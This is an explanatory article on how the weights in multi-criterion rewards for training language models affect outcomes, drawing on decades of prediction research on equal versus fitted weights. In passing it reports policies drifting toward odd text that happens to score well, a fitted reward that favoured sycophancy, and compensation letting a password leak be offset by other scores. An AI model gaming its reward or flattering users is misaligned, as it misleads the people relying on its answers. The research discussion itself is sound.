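# Why the weights in combined reward signals may matter less than expected, and when they matter

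## How several criteria become one reward

A reward is the number a training procedure uses to measure how good a model's output was. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually want answers to be accurate and helpful without helping anyone do harm. The training procedure still needs one number per answer, so developers usually score the answer on each criterion separately, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results. Research on prediction going back to 1938 suggests that, for some purposes at least, the exact weights matter less than one would think, even though they appear to set how much of one quality the developer will give up for another.

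### Training a model on a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question, then produces one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule for producing answers in this way. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way on medical and science questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a second language model graded them. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then made answers graded above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The next round began with the slightly changed model. Because GRPO compares answers to the same question, only differences between their rewards affect training. If all 16 answers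 score the same on some criterion, that criterion has no effect on the round, whatever its weight.

Left alone, this loop can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as, sometimes towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for drift. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the typical objective, which in words is:

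maximize: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. To compute it, we take answers from the current policy, divide each answer's probability by its probability at the start of training, and average the logarithms of these ratios. An answer whose probability has risen from 1% to 10% contributes a logarithm of about 2.3. Multiplying by the coefficient β gives the amount deducted from the reward. *Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) used β = 0.01 to train models to operate software tools, which would make the deduction for that answer 0.023. At β = 0.5 the deduction would be above 1, enough to cancel a perfect score on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to its starting point, even when moving further away would earn a higher score.

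### Where the scores come from

In symbols, the weighted sum is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

where r₁ is an answer's score on the first criterion, w₁ is the weight of that criterion, and so on through all k criteria. Only the proportions between the weights affect which answer comes out ahead: doubling every weight doubles every reward and leaves the order alone. (Against a fixed KL penalty, doubling every weight does have an effect, the same one as halving β.) Many developers divide the sum by the total of the weights, which keeps rewards comparable between questions that have different numbers of criteria.

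The scores can come from a trained reward model. Developers can build one by showing people pairs of answers, recording which answer they prefer, and training a model to give the preferred answer the higher score. Under the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues built two such models for *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025), one from judgments of helpfulness and one from judgments of harmlessness. A single reward model can also cover many criteria. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 19 outputs, for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, which it learned from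 numerical ratings instead of comparisons.

When a program can check the work, fixed rules determine the score. Abdelaziz and colleagues at IBM Research wanted models that call tools correctly, such as to move money between accounts in a simulated bank. A call gets a third of its validity score if the named tool exists, a third if the required parameters are present and of the right type, and a third if it runs without an error. Other rules add points for completing the necessary steps in order and deduct points for unnecessary calls.

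Developers write a rubric, a list of criteria in plain language, when no program can check what they care about, such as whether medical advice covers what a patient needs to know. A judge model, usually another language model, then checks the answer against each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer, and their judge answered yes or no for each. A judge can also give graded scores. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, computed these scores from how much more probable "yes" was than "no" in the judge model's output.

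These sources overlap. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) used a rubric to train AI agents to act safely, but programs checked almost every item. A judge model decided only whether the agent had refused a request.

### How developers set the weights

The simplest choice is to give every criterion the same weight. Fan and colleagues do this by averaging the scores on all criteria, and they describe summing or averaging raw scores as the default for rubric rewards. Maura-Rivero and colleagues define the combined reward in standard training as the plain average of the separate rewards. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, also call equal weights common, but object to them. In one of their examples, an answer that gets the capital of France wrong outscores one that correctly names Paris, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. If that rubric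 had only three equally weighted criteria (correctness, heading, closing), the wrong answer would score 2/3 and the right one 1/3. Correctness would need more than half of the total weight for the right answer to win.

Other developers set the weights by hand. Abdelaziz and colleagues give 0.5 to valid calls, 0.5 to completing the steps, 0.2 to choosing the right tools, 0.15 to efficiency and 0.1 to filling in the right values. They say they kept the last three small because large ones might suppress exploration early in training. They also report choosing the 0.1 partly by trial and error, and they saw no similar gains at much higher or lower values.

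Weighting a dozen criteria by hand for each of 20,000 questions is too much work, so Gunjal and colleagues had the language model that wrote the rubrics label each criterion by importance. They turned the labels into numbers: 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall", a mistake that the answer should avoid. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind, so the weights total 2.9. An answer that meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall, but meets neither of the others, scores 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. An answer that misses the essential criterion and meets the other three gets the same score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this property of weighted sums compensation, because a response can make up for failing a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones. A language model can also assign numerical weights without using labels.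 In the training runs that *Focal Reward* (2026) describes, GPT-4o did this once, before training began, after reading each question with its rubric.

Developers can also choose weights by training or testing with several settings and keeping the one that does best on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. *Search-G1* (2026) reports such a sweep for a question-answering model that can run searches, with one coefficient for relying on the evidence found and another for a penalty on searching. The researchers kept every setting whose share of exactly correct answers on validation questions was within 0.02 of the best, chose among those by a second measure, and then favored fewer searches per question. They did not use the final test questions to make the choice. Loye and colleagues used benchmarks for a coarser choice, between a fixed set of weights and weights that a judge model wrote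 for each task, and kept the fixed set.

The most elaborate method fits the weights to preferences. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its model Claude, a long document on how Claude should behave, into a rubric of 329 criteria and used 89 of them. The models they were about to train scored candidate answers on these criteria and ranked the same answers, using the constitution as a guide. A statistical procedure then found the weights for which the weighted sum of the scores best predicted the rankings. Weights fitted this way reflect any faults in the preferences. For one model, Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could replace it with a penalty.

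These weights don't have to stay fixed. Wang and colleagues let them depend on the question, so that safety could count for more when a prompt invites an unsafe answer and less when it asks for help with mathematics. In *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) adjust the weights of a 34-term reward during training. They reason that a term's influence depends on both its weight and how much its value varies between answers.

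### Scales and correlation

To illustrate that remark about variation, here are five invented answers to one question, scored for accuracy from 0 to 100 and for clarity from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Accuracy, standardized | Clarity, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 | −1.41 | −0.71 |
| B | 50 | 1 | −0.71 | −1.41 |
| C | 60 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
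| E | 80 | 4 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

Adding the raw scores with equal weights gives E 84 points and D 75. Clarity barely affects the totals because the clarity scores span only 4 points, while each step in accuracy is 10. Standardizing a score means subtracting the criterion's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the mean. Accuracy has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 14.1; clarity has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. After standardizing, every criterion has mean zero and standard deviation one, and D and E tie at 2.12 with equal weights. Prediction researchers call equal weights on standardized scores "unit weights".

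Correlation measures how closely two criteria rise and fall together. It is the average product of their standardized scores, and it runs from −1 (one falls in exact proportion as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise in exact proportion). In the table it is 0.8, so the more accurate answers also tend to be clearer. Real criteria can also overlap in unwanted ways. Wang and colleagues found that most of their 19 criteria correlated highly with verbosity, so adding them up would reward length repeatedly. From each criterion, they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score just large enough to bring its correlation with verbosity to zero.

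With weights of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on clarity, E's standardized scores combine to 1.20 and D's to 0.92. Swapping the weights reverses the order, giving D 1.20 and E 0.92. E beats C under any positive weights because it is better on both criteria. Of the ten possible pairs in the table, only two (A with B, and D with E) can change order. If the clarity scores were reversed, making the correlation −0.8, eight of the ten could change order.

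### What it means for the weights to matter

When people say that the weights matter, they may mean that the weights change which answers score higher, how good the trained model is by the developer's true priorities, or what the model does, for better or worse.

Answers D and E show that changing the weights can change a model's behaviour without making the developer worse off. Suppose that training leads the model to write answers like whichever one scores highest. Changing the weights from 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for clarity to 0.3 and 0.7 puts D on top in place of E. The model's answers become clearer and less accurate, and users might well notice. A developer who cares equally about standardized accuracy and standardized clarity loses nothing, because D and E are worth the same to them. A developer whose true priorities are 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for clarity is worse off, because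 E is worth 1.34 to them and D only 0.78.

Experiments raise the same ambiguity. When Gaebler and colleagues increased the weight on helpfulness, the models they trained gave more helpful answers and also more harmful ones. Judging whether the models improved requires deciding how much harm to accept for a given gain in helpfulness.

Researchers who study prediction have mostly looked at the quality of the result, and they found what statisticians call a flat maximum, meaning that a wide range of weights does almost as well as the best ones. But they work with cases that already exist, and changing the weights does not change those cases. A model in training keeps writing new answers in response to the reward, and its later answers may be very different from the ones first used to compare the weights. The question is whether weights that rank existing answers almost identically also produce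 almost equally good models, and when they stop doing so.

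## What prediction research found about equal weights

Psychologists came across the flat maximum while comparing experts with formulas. For example, they might ask an admissions committee to predict how well applicants would do in graduate school, then give the same facts about each applicant to a formula that computed a weighted sum. Researchers call these facts predictors, and they play the same role in the formula as criteria do in a weighted reward. The psychologists then measured how well the predictions correlated with the outcome, such as the students' later grades.

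The formulas usually predicted better. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed 25 years of these comparisons and found no study in which clinical judgment beat a formula that used the same information. "Improper" models, whose weights are chosen by intuition, set equal, or drawn at random rather than optimized, also predicted well.

### Random weights against experts

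A formula fitted to an expert's predictions, so that it copies how the expert seems to weight the facts, usually predicts the real outcome better than the expert does. In a University of Illinois study, this held for all 80 judges. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, argued in 1971 that the formula keeps the expert's sound principles and leaves out the effects of headaches and boredom. Dawes withdrew that explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972). A research assistant had tried random weights and, to Dawes's surprise, they predicted on average about as well as the experts' weights.

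The weights were random in size but not in direction. Dawes first decided, from general knowledge, whether a high score on each predictor should count for or against a good outcome, and reversed the ones that counted against. For each predictor, a computer then drew a number from a normal distribution with standard deviation one, dropped any minus sign, and used the result as the weight. About one weight in ten drawn this way is below 0.13 and one in ten is above 1.64, so in a set of ten the largest is typically more than ten times the smallest. The computer applied the weights to standardized scores, correlated the sums with the outcome, and repeated the whole procedure 10,000 times for each data set. Drawing the weights from a uniform distribution gave essentially the same results. Dawes and Corrigan published the experiment in 1974, and Dawes's 1979 article sets out these correlations:

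| Outcome | Judges | Copies of judges | Random positive weights (average) | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Best weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Illinois students' grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
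| Oregon faculty's ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Values of drawn ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | none | .97 |

In the first row, 29 clinical psychologists tried to predict from 11 personality test scores which of 861 psychiatric patients would later be diagnosed with psychosis. The next two rows cover the same 90 psychology students, described by 10 predictors such as aptitude tests, college grades and peer ratings, so four of the numbers repeat. The row on faculty ratings covers 111 students and three predictors: an entrance exam, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The admissions committee made the judgments in that row, and Dawes could compare its ratings with the outcome for only 23 of the students. The ellipses come from a laboratory task in which the experimenters calculated each figure's value from its size, shape and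 grayness.

The last two columns are for regression, the standard method for finding the weights that predict best. Under "new cases", researchers chose the weights using one group of people and tested them on another, which is called cross-validation. Under "same cases", they tested the weights on the people used to choose them. No other weights can do better on those people, so this column overstates how well regression predicts for new people.

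For the Illinois grades, equal weights reached .60, compared with .57 for fitted weights and .33 for expert judges. The experts' implied weights beat the average random set by .01 at most in the first four rows, and did much worse than it for the faculty ratings. The judges' sense of each predictor's importance therefore added almost nothing beyond knowing which direction it should count. This is a reason to test whether importance labels from a language model, like those Gunjal and colleagues used, beat equal weights.

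Mathematically, equal weights had to predict better than the average set of random weights. If two weighted sums each correlate .5 with the outcome and .8 with each other, their average correlates .53 with the outcome, because averaging cancels part of what is peculiar to each sum and keeps what they share with the outcome. Averaging all 10,000 random formulas gives, in effect, the formula with equal weights.

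### Two reasons for the result

One reason is that weighted sums of the same predictors tend to be similar even when the weights differ. If two standardized predictors are uncorrelated, a sum that doubles the first and a sum that doubles the second correlate .80, and the correlation is higher if the predictors are positively correlated. Samuel Wilks derived the general formula in 1938, and *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) proved that equal weights often lose very little accuracy compared with the best weights. Dawes notes that the sums are generally similar as long as the predictors are not negatively correlated.

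The other reason is that regression fits its weights partly to noise in the sample. If the few very sociable students in a sample happen to get high grades, regression gives sociability a large weight, and its predictions for the next year's students are worse. Equal weights avoid this error because they aren't estimated from the sample. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per predictor to predict new cases better than equal weights do.

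The two reasons matter to different degrees in different rows of the table. The Illinois study had only nine students per predictor. Adjusted R², a standard correction for fitting and testing weights on the same people, lowers the .69 to about .64, a rough estimate of what the best possible weights could achieve. By that estimate, equal weights lose about .04 because they ignore real differences in the predictors' importance, and fitted weights lose about .07 because of noise.

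The psychiatric study had the most data per predictor, with 78 patients for each. Fitted weights had a correlation of .46 with diagnoses, both in the patients used to fit them and in new patients, so noise barely reduced their accuracy. Equal weights reached only .34. Based on the squared correlations, fitted weights accounted for 21% of the variation in diagnoses and equal weights for 12%.

### How much data fitted weights need

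Later researchers revised Dawes's threshold both upward and downward. Ayres (2020) collects several older simulations in *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Ordinary Least Squares Versus Equal Weights*. In one, fitted weights needed 200 observations to outperform equal weights, and in another they needed 120 to match them. In a third, with samples of 20, equal weights did best in 16 of 18 simulated populations.

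Ayres's simulations favored fitted weights when the samples were larger, when the predictors differed more in how well they predicted the outcome, and when the predictors correlated more strongly with each other. Correlation between predictors can favor fitted weights because it can make some of the best weights negative, although it makes weighted sums more alike when all the weights are positive. Suppose that two predictors correlate .8 with each other, and that one correlates .5 with the outcome and the other .2. The best weights are then 0.94 and −0.56, and the weighted sum correlates .60 with the outcome, compared with .37 for equal weights. The length of an answer could behave like the weaker predictor. Longer answers may get higher ratings because they tend to be more helpful, although readers would prefer the shorter of two equally helpful answers.

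Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, ran a larger comparison. They drew samples from big sets of real and synthetic data, chose weights on each sample by several methods, and tested the weights on the full set. They argued strongly against regression. The statistics blog Minimally Sufficient, in *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions"* (2018), quotes their advice that social scientists should use regression weights only if prediction errors are unusually small or they have more than 100 observations per predictor. The blogger accepts that equal weights can predict better when data are few and noisy, but objects that the method ignores the data, leaving even the signs of the weights to experts, when a statistician should learn from data as they accumulate.

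In *Simpler Isn't Better*, a doctoral dissertation at Vanderbilt University, Nelson (2018) partially replicated the contest and gave nearly the opposite advice. Nelson restricted the simulations to conditions plausible in the social sciences and found that equal weights could perform quite differently from what Dana and Dawes had described. Nelson advised researchers to keep using regression except in the rare case where they have strong prior knowledge of how the predictors and the outcome are related.

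Simulation results depend heavily on how unequal the simulated predictors are. Tests on real data don't require researchers to choose this, and they give equal weights some support. *Simple Regression Models* (2017) compared simple and state-of-the-art methods on 60 real data sets. Equal weights routinely outperformed the state-of-the-art methods, especially when there was little training data, although no simple method predicted well on every data set. There is probably no single number of observations per predictor at which estimated weights become better than equal ones, because that number depends on how much the right weights would improve prediction.

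### Elections and economic forecasts

Election forecasters have few past elections to work with. In *Improving forecasts using equally weighted predictors*, Graefe (2015) replaced the fitted weights in nine established models of US elections with equal ones. Over the ten elections from 1976 to 2012, this reduced the average error by 4%. A model that gave equal weights to all the variables from all nine models had an error 29% lower than the most accurate original model. When Graefe, Green and Armstrong (2016) included Australian models, equal weights cut the error by 10%, and equal weights on the full set of variables cut it by 26%. In both studies, most of the improvement came from including more of the relevant variables.

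The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed Graefe's results in a blog post that borrows Dawes's title, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*. As a compromise, he suggested starting from the assumption that the weights are close to each other and letting them differ only as far as the data justify. He had not tried this on these models.

Economists have the same problem when they combine several forecasts of, for example, economic growth into one. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that the plain average often does better than a weighted one, although in theory the more accurate forecasters should get more weight. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle.

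Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, point out that noise can explain the puzzle only if the best weights have little to offer in the first place. Under favorable conditions for regression, their comparison comes down to a simple rule. Fitting the weights pays off, on average, when

gain from the best weights > (m − 1) / T

where m is the number of forecasts and T is the number of past periods available for fitting. The gain is the percentage by which the average's squared error exceeds that of the best weights. With seven forecasts and 100 past periods, the right-hand side is 6%. Elliott and Liao simulated many sets of forecasters who were equally accurate and whose errors did not correlate negatively, and most of the gains were below 5%. For seven forecasters, nearly all the gains were too small to justify fitting with 100 periods, and about 90% were still too small with 200.

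Elliott and Liao's assumptions resemble what they saw in a long-running survey of professional forecasters of the US economy, whose errors were similar in size and positively correlated. The plain average beat fitted weights on new periods in about half of the 6,648 groups of three they formed from these forecasters. Weighting can help a lot if one forecaster is much better than the others, or if errors are negatively correlated and so can cancel out. In the worst cases for averaging that they identified under their assumptions, the best policy was to drop some forecasters and average the rest.

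A study that finds no difference between sets of weights may also have missed one. According to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), errors in the underlying forecasting models can hide even large differences due to the weights, so the usual tests have little power to detect an advantage for better weights.

In the newest work, *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization*, Lee and Lee (2026) combined 119 forecasts of five monthly US series. They had 480 months for fitting, or about four per weight, and plain regression's squared error was 1.14 to 2.06 times that of the average. They then started from the average and departed from it only where this reduced past errors. One month ahead, one version had a squared error 12% to 13% lower than the average's for unemployment and two measures of inflation. Three months ahead, it did slightly worse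 than the average on inflation and about 5% better on unemployment. The method resembles Gelman's compromise, and its results suggest that the data held information about the weights that plain regression could not extract.

### What this means with plentiful preference data

More data reduces the noise in fitted weights, so a laboratory with a large collection of human preferences cannot defend equal weights by citing Dawes's small samples. The extra data does not affect how similar differently weighted sums are, because that depends on the weights and on how the scores correlate.

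Gaebler and colleagues fitted weights for 89 criteria. At 15 or 20 observations per criterion, Dawes's rule would require 1,335 to 1,780 judged answers. Dana and Dawes ask for 100 per predictor, which is still only 8,900. With 100,000 judgments, the loss from fitting the weights would be about 0.09% under Elliott and Liao's rule. That rule is for squared errors in forecasts, not choices between answers, so it is only a rough guide, but the loss is clearly small. The laboratory can fit the weights and test them against equal weights on judgments it set aside, to see how flat the maximum is. If the two predict preferences almost equally well, the choice of weights makes little difference to that task. If the gap is like the one in the psychiatric study, using equal weights discards useful information.

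Disagreement among the judges does little to change this. Dawes observed in 1972 that random error in the outcome shrinks all the fitted weights by the same factor on average, which leaves their proportions intact. The error also makes each estimate less precise, but a larger sample makes up for that. If judges consistently favor flattery, however, as the positive weight on sycophancy for Gemma 3 12B suggests can happen, a larger sample only makes the estimate of this shared bias more precise.

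The small-sample argument still applies to many rubric rewards. With the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, fitting separate weights for each question would leave about one or two answers per criterion, when there should be 15 or 20 under Dawes's rule. There may also be no outcome to fit the weights to. Dawes gives the example of a graduate school that would like to admit people who will have fulfilling careers but cannot measure this for decades. The school can still standardize and add up test scores, grades and letters of recommendation.

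Even a large set of human judgments covers only the answers the model was giving when the judgments were collected. Elliott and Liao note that if the best weights drift over time, regression recovers an average of past best weights, not the ones needed now. Training could cause such drift by changing the model's answers. Equal weights avoid this problem because they are not estimated from old data, but they may still be wrong for the new answers. More generally, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* that research on equal weights does not by itself establish that equal-weight formulas predict better in unfamiliar conditions.

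### Dawes's conditions

Dawes argued that equal weights work when the predictors are well chosen, and that experts are good at choosing them. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the recorded features did.

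Adding a weak predictor with equal weight can make predictions worse. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* examines this problem for hiring tests. Suppose one test correlates .5 with job performance and a second test, uncorrelated with the first, correlates .1. The best weights raise the correlation slightly, to .51, but equal weights lower it to .42, so an employer using equal weights would do better to drop the second test. A rubric that gives a heading as much weight as a correct answer may have the same problem.

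The signs must also be right, because Dawes randomized only the sizes of the weights and kept their signs correct. The right sign can be hard to guess for a predictor that overlaps heavily with a better one, as in the answer-length example.

Equal weighting requires standardized scores, for the same reason as in the earlier example of accuracy and clarity scores. Dawes calls it "nonsensical" to give equal weights to raw exam scores and grade averages. So developers who add raw rubric scores with equal weights may not be using the method Dawes tested.

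Finally, a higher score on each predictor should go with a better outcome whatever the other scores are. Dawes calls this a conditionally monotone relationship, and it need not be a straight line. The experimenters calculated the value of each ellipse by multiplying its three measurements in pairs and adding the products, and a plain sum of the measurements still correlated .97 with the result. Some predictors that break the condition are easy to fix. If answers can be too short or too long, a developer can score how close each one comes to a suitable length. Refusals are harder to handle because no fixed weight is right both for dangerous requests, where refusing is good, and for harmless ones, where it is bad.

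Requirements that an answer must meet are harder for a weighted sum to capture. Dawes and a colleague, Mark Gold, studied an outcome that is good only if two predictors both pass a threshold. If the measurements are exact, the good cases fill a rectangular corner of the graph, and no straight line properly separates them from the bad ones. As measurement error grows, the best boundary gets closer to a straight line, and a weighted sum becomes a good approximation. Dawes's psychological tests had a lot of this error, but a program that reliably checks whether an agent has leaked a password has little, so in a weighted sum, high scores elsewhere can still wrongly make up for a leak.

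## Why different weights give similar scores

Calculating how similar two weighted sums are doesn't require an outcome to predict, so the method works as well for a language model's answers as for Dawes's students and patients.

### The correlation between two weighted sums

Suppose one developer scores answers by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, where X and Y are standardized and uncorrelated. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation. Both scores have a mean of 0, so their covariance is the average of their product, 2X² + 5XY + 2Y². X² and Y² each average 1, because standardized scores have a variance of 1, and XY averages 0, so the covariance is 4. Each score has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of √5, so the correlation is 4/5, the .80 given earlier.

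If X and Y have a correlation of r, then XY averages r instead of 0. The covariance becomes 4 + 5r and each variance becomes 5 + 4r. The correlation between the two sums is .93 at r = .5 and .50 at r = −.5. At r = −.8 it is exactly zero, so one developer's score for an answer doesn't help predict whether the other will score it above or below average.

The same multiplication works for any number of criteria and any scales:

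ρ(w, v) = w′Sv / √(w′Sw × v′Sv)

Here w and v are the two developers' lists of weights, and S is the covariance matrix, a table with each criterion's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of criteria elsewhere. Multiplying each entry of the table by the first developer's weight for its row and the second developer's weight for its column, then adding the results, gives w′Sv, the covariance of the two developers' weighted sums. The variances of those sums are w′Sw and v′Sv.

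### Equal weights against unequal ones

The formula becomes easier to read if all k criteria are standardized and every pair has the same correlation r (without a subscript, to distinguish it from the scores r₁, r₂ and so on). Each criterion has a covariance of 1 with itself and r with each of the others, so its covariance with the plain sum is 1 + (k − 1)r. If the unequal weights have mean m, their sum's covariance with the plain sum is then km(1 + (k − 1)r). The plain sum has variance k(1 + (k − 1)r), and the unequally weighted one has variance km²(1 + (k − 1)r + (1 − r)c²), where c² is the variance of the weights divided by their squared mean. Squaring the covariance and dividing by both variances leaves

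ρ² = (1 + (k − 1)r) / (1 + (k − 1)r + (1 − r)c²)

*Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement* (Newman, 1976) uses this formula, taken from a textbook, to examine when people making complex decisions need to weight their criteria.

With five criteria that correlate .3 with each other, the numerator is 2.2. Weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2, so c² is 2/9, or 0.22. ρ² is then 2.2/2.36, and the weighted score correlates .97 with the equally weighted score, even though the largest weight is five times the smallest. Weights of 8, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have a c² of 1.36, and the correlation falls to .84. The table repeats the calculation for other values of r.

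| Correlation between criteria (r) | Weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Weights 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | All weight on one criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| .6 | .99 | .93 | .82 |
| .3 | .97 | .84 | .66 |
| 0 | .90 | .65 | .45 |
| −.1 | .84 | .53 | .35 |
| −.2 | .65 | .33 | .20 |

The last column is the worst case for weights that are all positive or zero. Putting everything on one criterion makes c² equal to k − 1, its largest possible value, and the formula reduces to

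lowest ρ² = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth published this lower bound in 1975. It is a correlation of .71 for two uncorrelated criteria, but only .32 for ten. Newman reports that Einhorn considered such minimum values far too pessimistic for real applications, because people seldom use weights that extreme.

Newman used importance ranks as weights, so the most important of ten criteria gets a weight of 10 and the least important a weight of 1. Even with uncorrelated criteria, ρ² was never below about .79 for two to ten criteria. It cannot fall below .75 for any number of criteria, because c² for ranks is always less than 1/3. Scores weighted by rank therefore correlate at least .87 with equally weighted scores, unless some of the criteria are negatively correlated.

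The importance labels of Gunjal and colleagues, which range from 0.3 to 1.0, are milder still. For a rubric with one criterion of each kind, c² is 0.14, and the weighted sum would correlate .94 with a plain one if the criteria were standardized and uncorrelated. At r = .3 the figure would be .98. No mixture of these labels can raise c² above 0.41, so the correlation for uncorrelated criteria stays above .84 whatever the rubric. (Yes-or-no scores are not standardized, and a criterion that nearly every answer meets has less effect than its label suggests.)

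Negative correlations are different, as the bottom rows of the table show. The plain sum varies less as r falls, because high scores on some criteria are offset by low scores on others. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) gives the lowest possible correlation shared by all pairs of k criteria as −1/(k − 1), which is −1 for two criteria and −.14 for eight. At that limit, every answer gets the same total under equal weights, so only unequal weights can produce a preference between answers. For five criteria the minimum is −.25, so even a correlation of −.2 is close to it.

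### Two sets of unequal weights

Two weighted sums can each correlate highly with the plain sum but less highly with each other. In the example with five criteria and r = .3, one developer might use weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and another might use 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both sums correlate .97 with the plain sum but only .87 with each other, which is still high given that the developers rank the criteria in opposite orders of importance.

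There are 120 ways to assign those five numbers to the criteria, and all of them correlate .97 with equal weights. *Fungible weights in multiple regression* (Waller, 2008) shows more generally that, in regression with three or more predictors, any set of weights other than the best one belongs to an infinite family of sets that predict exactly equally well. So a developer's hand-set weights can predict people's preferences nearly as well as fitted weights do without resembling the fitted weights or reflecting what people care about most.

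### What happens with many criteria

As Newman summarizes Wilks's 1938 paper, *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*, the average correlation between two weighted sums of k criteria differs from 1 by an amount on the order of 1/k. The correlation therefore approaches 1 as the number of criteria grows, and it does so faster when the criteria correlate more strongly. Wainer's main conditions are that a high score on every criterion should count in the right direction and that the criteria should correlate positively with each other.

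The formula for equal weights shows where the 1/k comes from. If two sets of positive weights are drawn independently at random, each weighted sum correlates ρ with the plain sum. Because the two sums differ from the plain sum in unrelated ways, their correlation with each other is about ρ². The numerator of ρ² grows in proportion to k when r is positive, while the extra term in the denominator, (1 − r)c², stays the same size. The weights that Dawes drew at random have a c² of about 0.57. With r = .3, two such sets give sums that correlate about .90 for 10 criteria, .94 for 20, .97 for 40 and .98 for 80, so doubling the number of criteria roughly halves the gap from a perfect correlation.

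If the criteria are uncorrelated, adding more of them does not make the scores from different weights more similar. The numerator stays at 1, and the scores from two random sets of weights of this kind correlate about .64 whether there are 20 criteria or 2,000. Newman's conclusion that weights are unimportant for uncorrelated criteria as well as positively correlated ones is therefore too broad. It is roughly true for rank weights, because they are never very unequal.

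Wilks's result is also about averages over many possible sets of weights, and a particular set can behave quite differently. Although adding criteria makes typical weights matter less, it makes extreme weights matter more. If a developer has five criteria that correlate .3 and puts all the weight on one of them, the resulting scores correlate .66 with the plain sum. With 80 such criteria, the correlation is only .56.

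### The equal weights theorem and its correction

Wainer's 1976 theorem expresses the similarity as a loss of accuracy in predicting an outcome. It assumes k uncorrelated, standardized predictors whose correct regression coefficients are equally likely to take any value between .25 and .75. According to the theorem, if a forecaster replaces all the coefficients with .5, the expected loss is less than k/96 of the outcome's variance.

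That constant is half the correct value. When predictors are uncorrelated, using .5 in place of a correct coefficient β loses (β − .5)² of the variance, so the expected loss for each predictor is the average of this square as β ranges from .25 to .75. Wainer's proof integrates the square over that interval and gets 1/96, but an average also requires dividing by the interval's length, .5, which gives 1/48. The same error appears in a warm-up example with a coefficient between .8 and 1, where the article gives an expected loss of .00067 instead of .0033.

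The Dutch researchers Pijl and Nijsse (1977) caught the error within about a year. A footnote in their *Een empirisch onderzoek naar de bruikbaarheid van vereenvoudigde gewichten in multipele regressieanalyses* states that k/96 should be k/48. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, credits J. E. Laughlin with correcting the theorem in 1978. McClelland's 1978 report still gives the loss for two predictors as at most 2.1% (2/96), when it should be 4.2%.

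Rozeboom raised a more damaging objection, that the theorem's assumptions can hold for at most three predictors. The squared coefficients of uncorrelated, standardized predictors add up to the share of the outcome's variance that they explain, which can't exceed 100%. Coefficients spread evenly between .25 and .75 have an average square of 0.27, so four of them would explain 108% of the variance on average. With three, the correct coefficients explain 81% on average and equal weights explain 75%.

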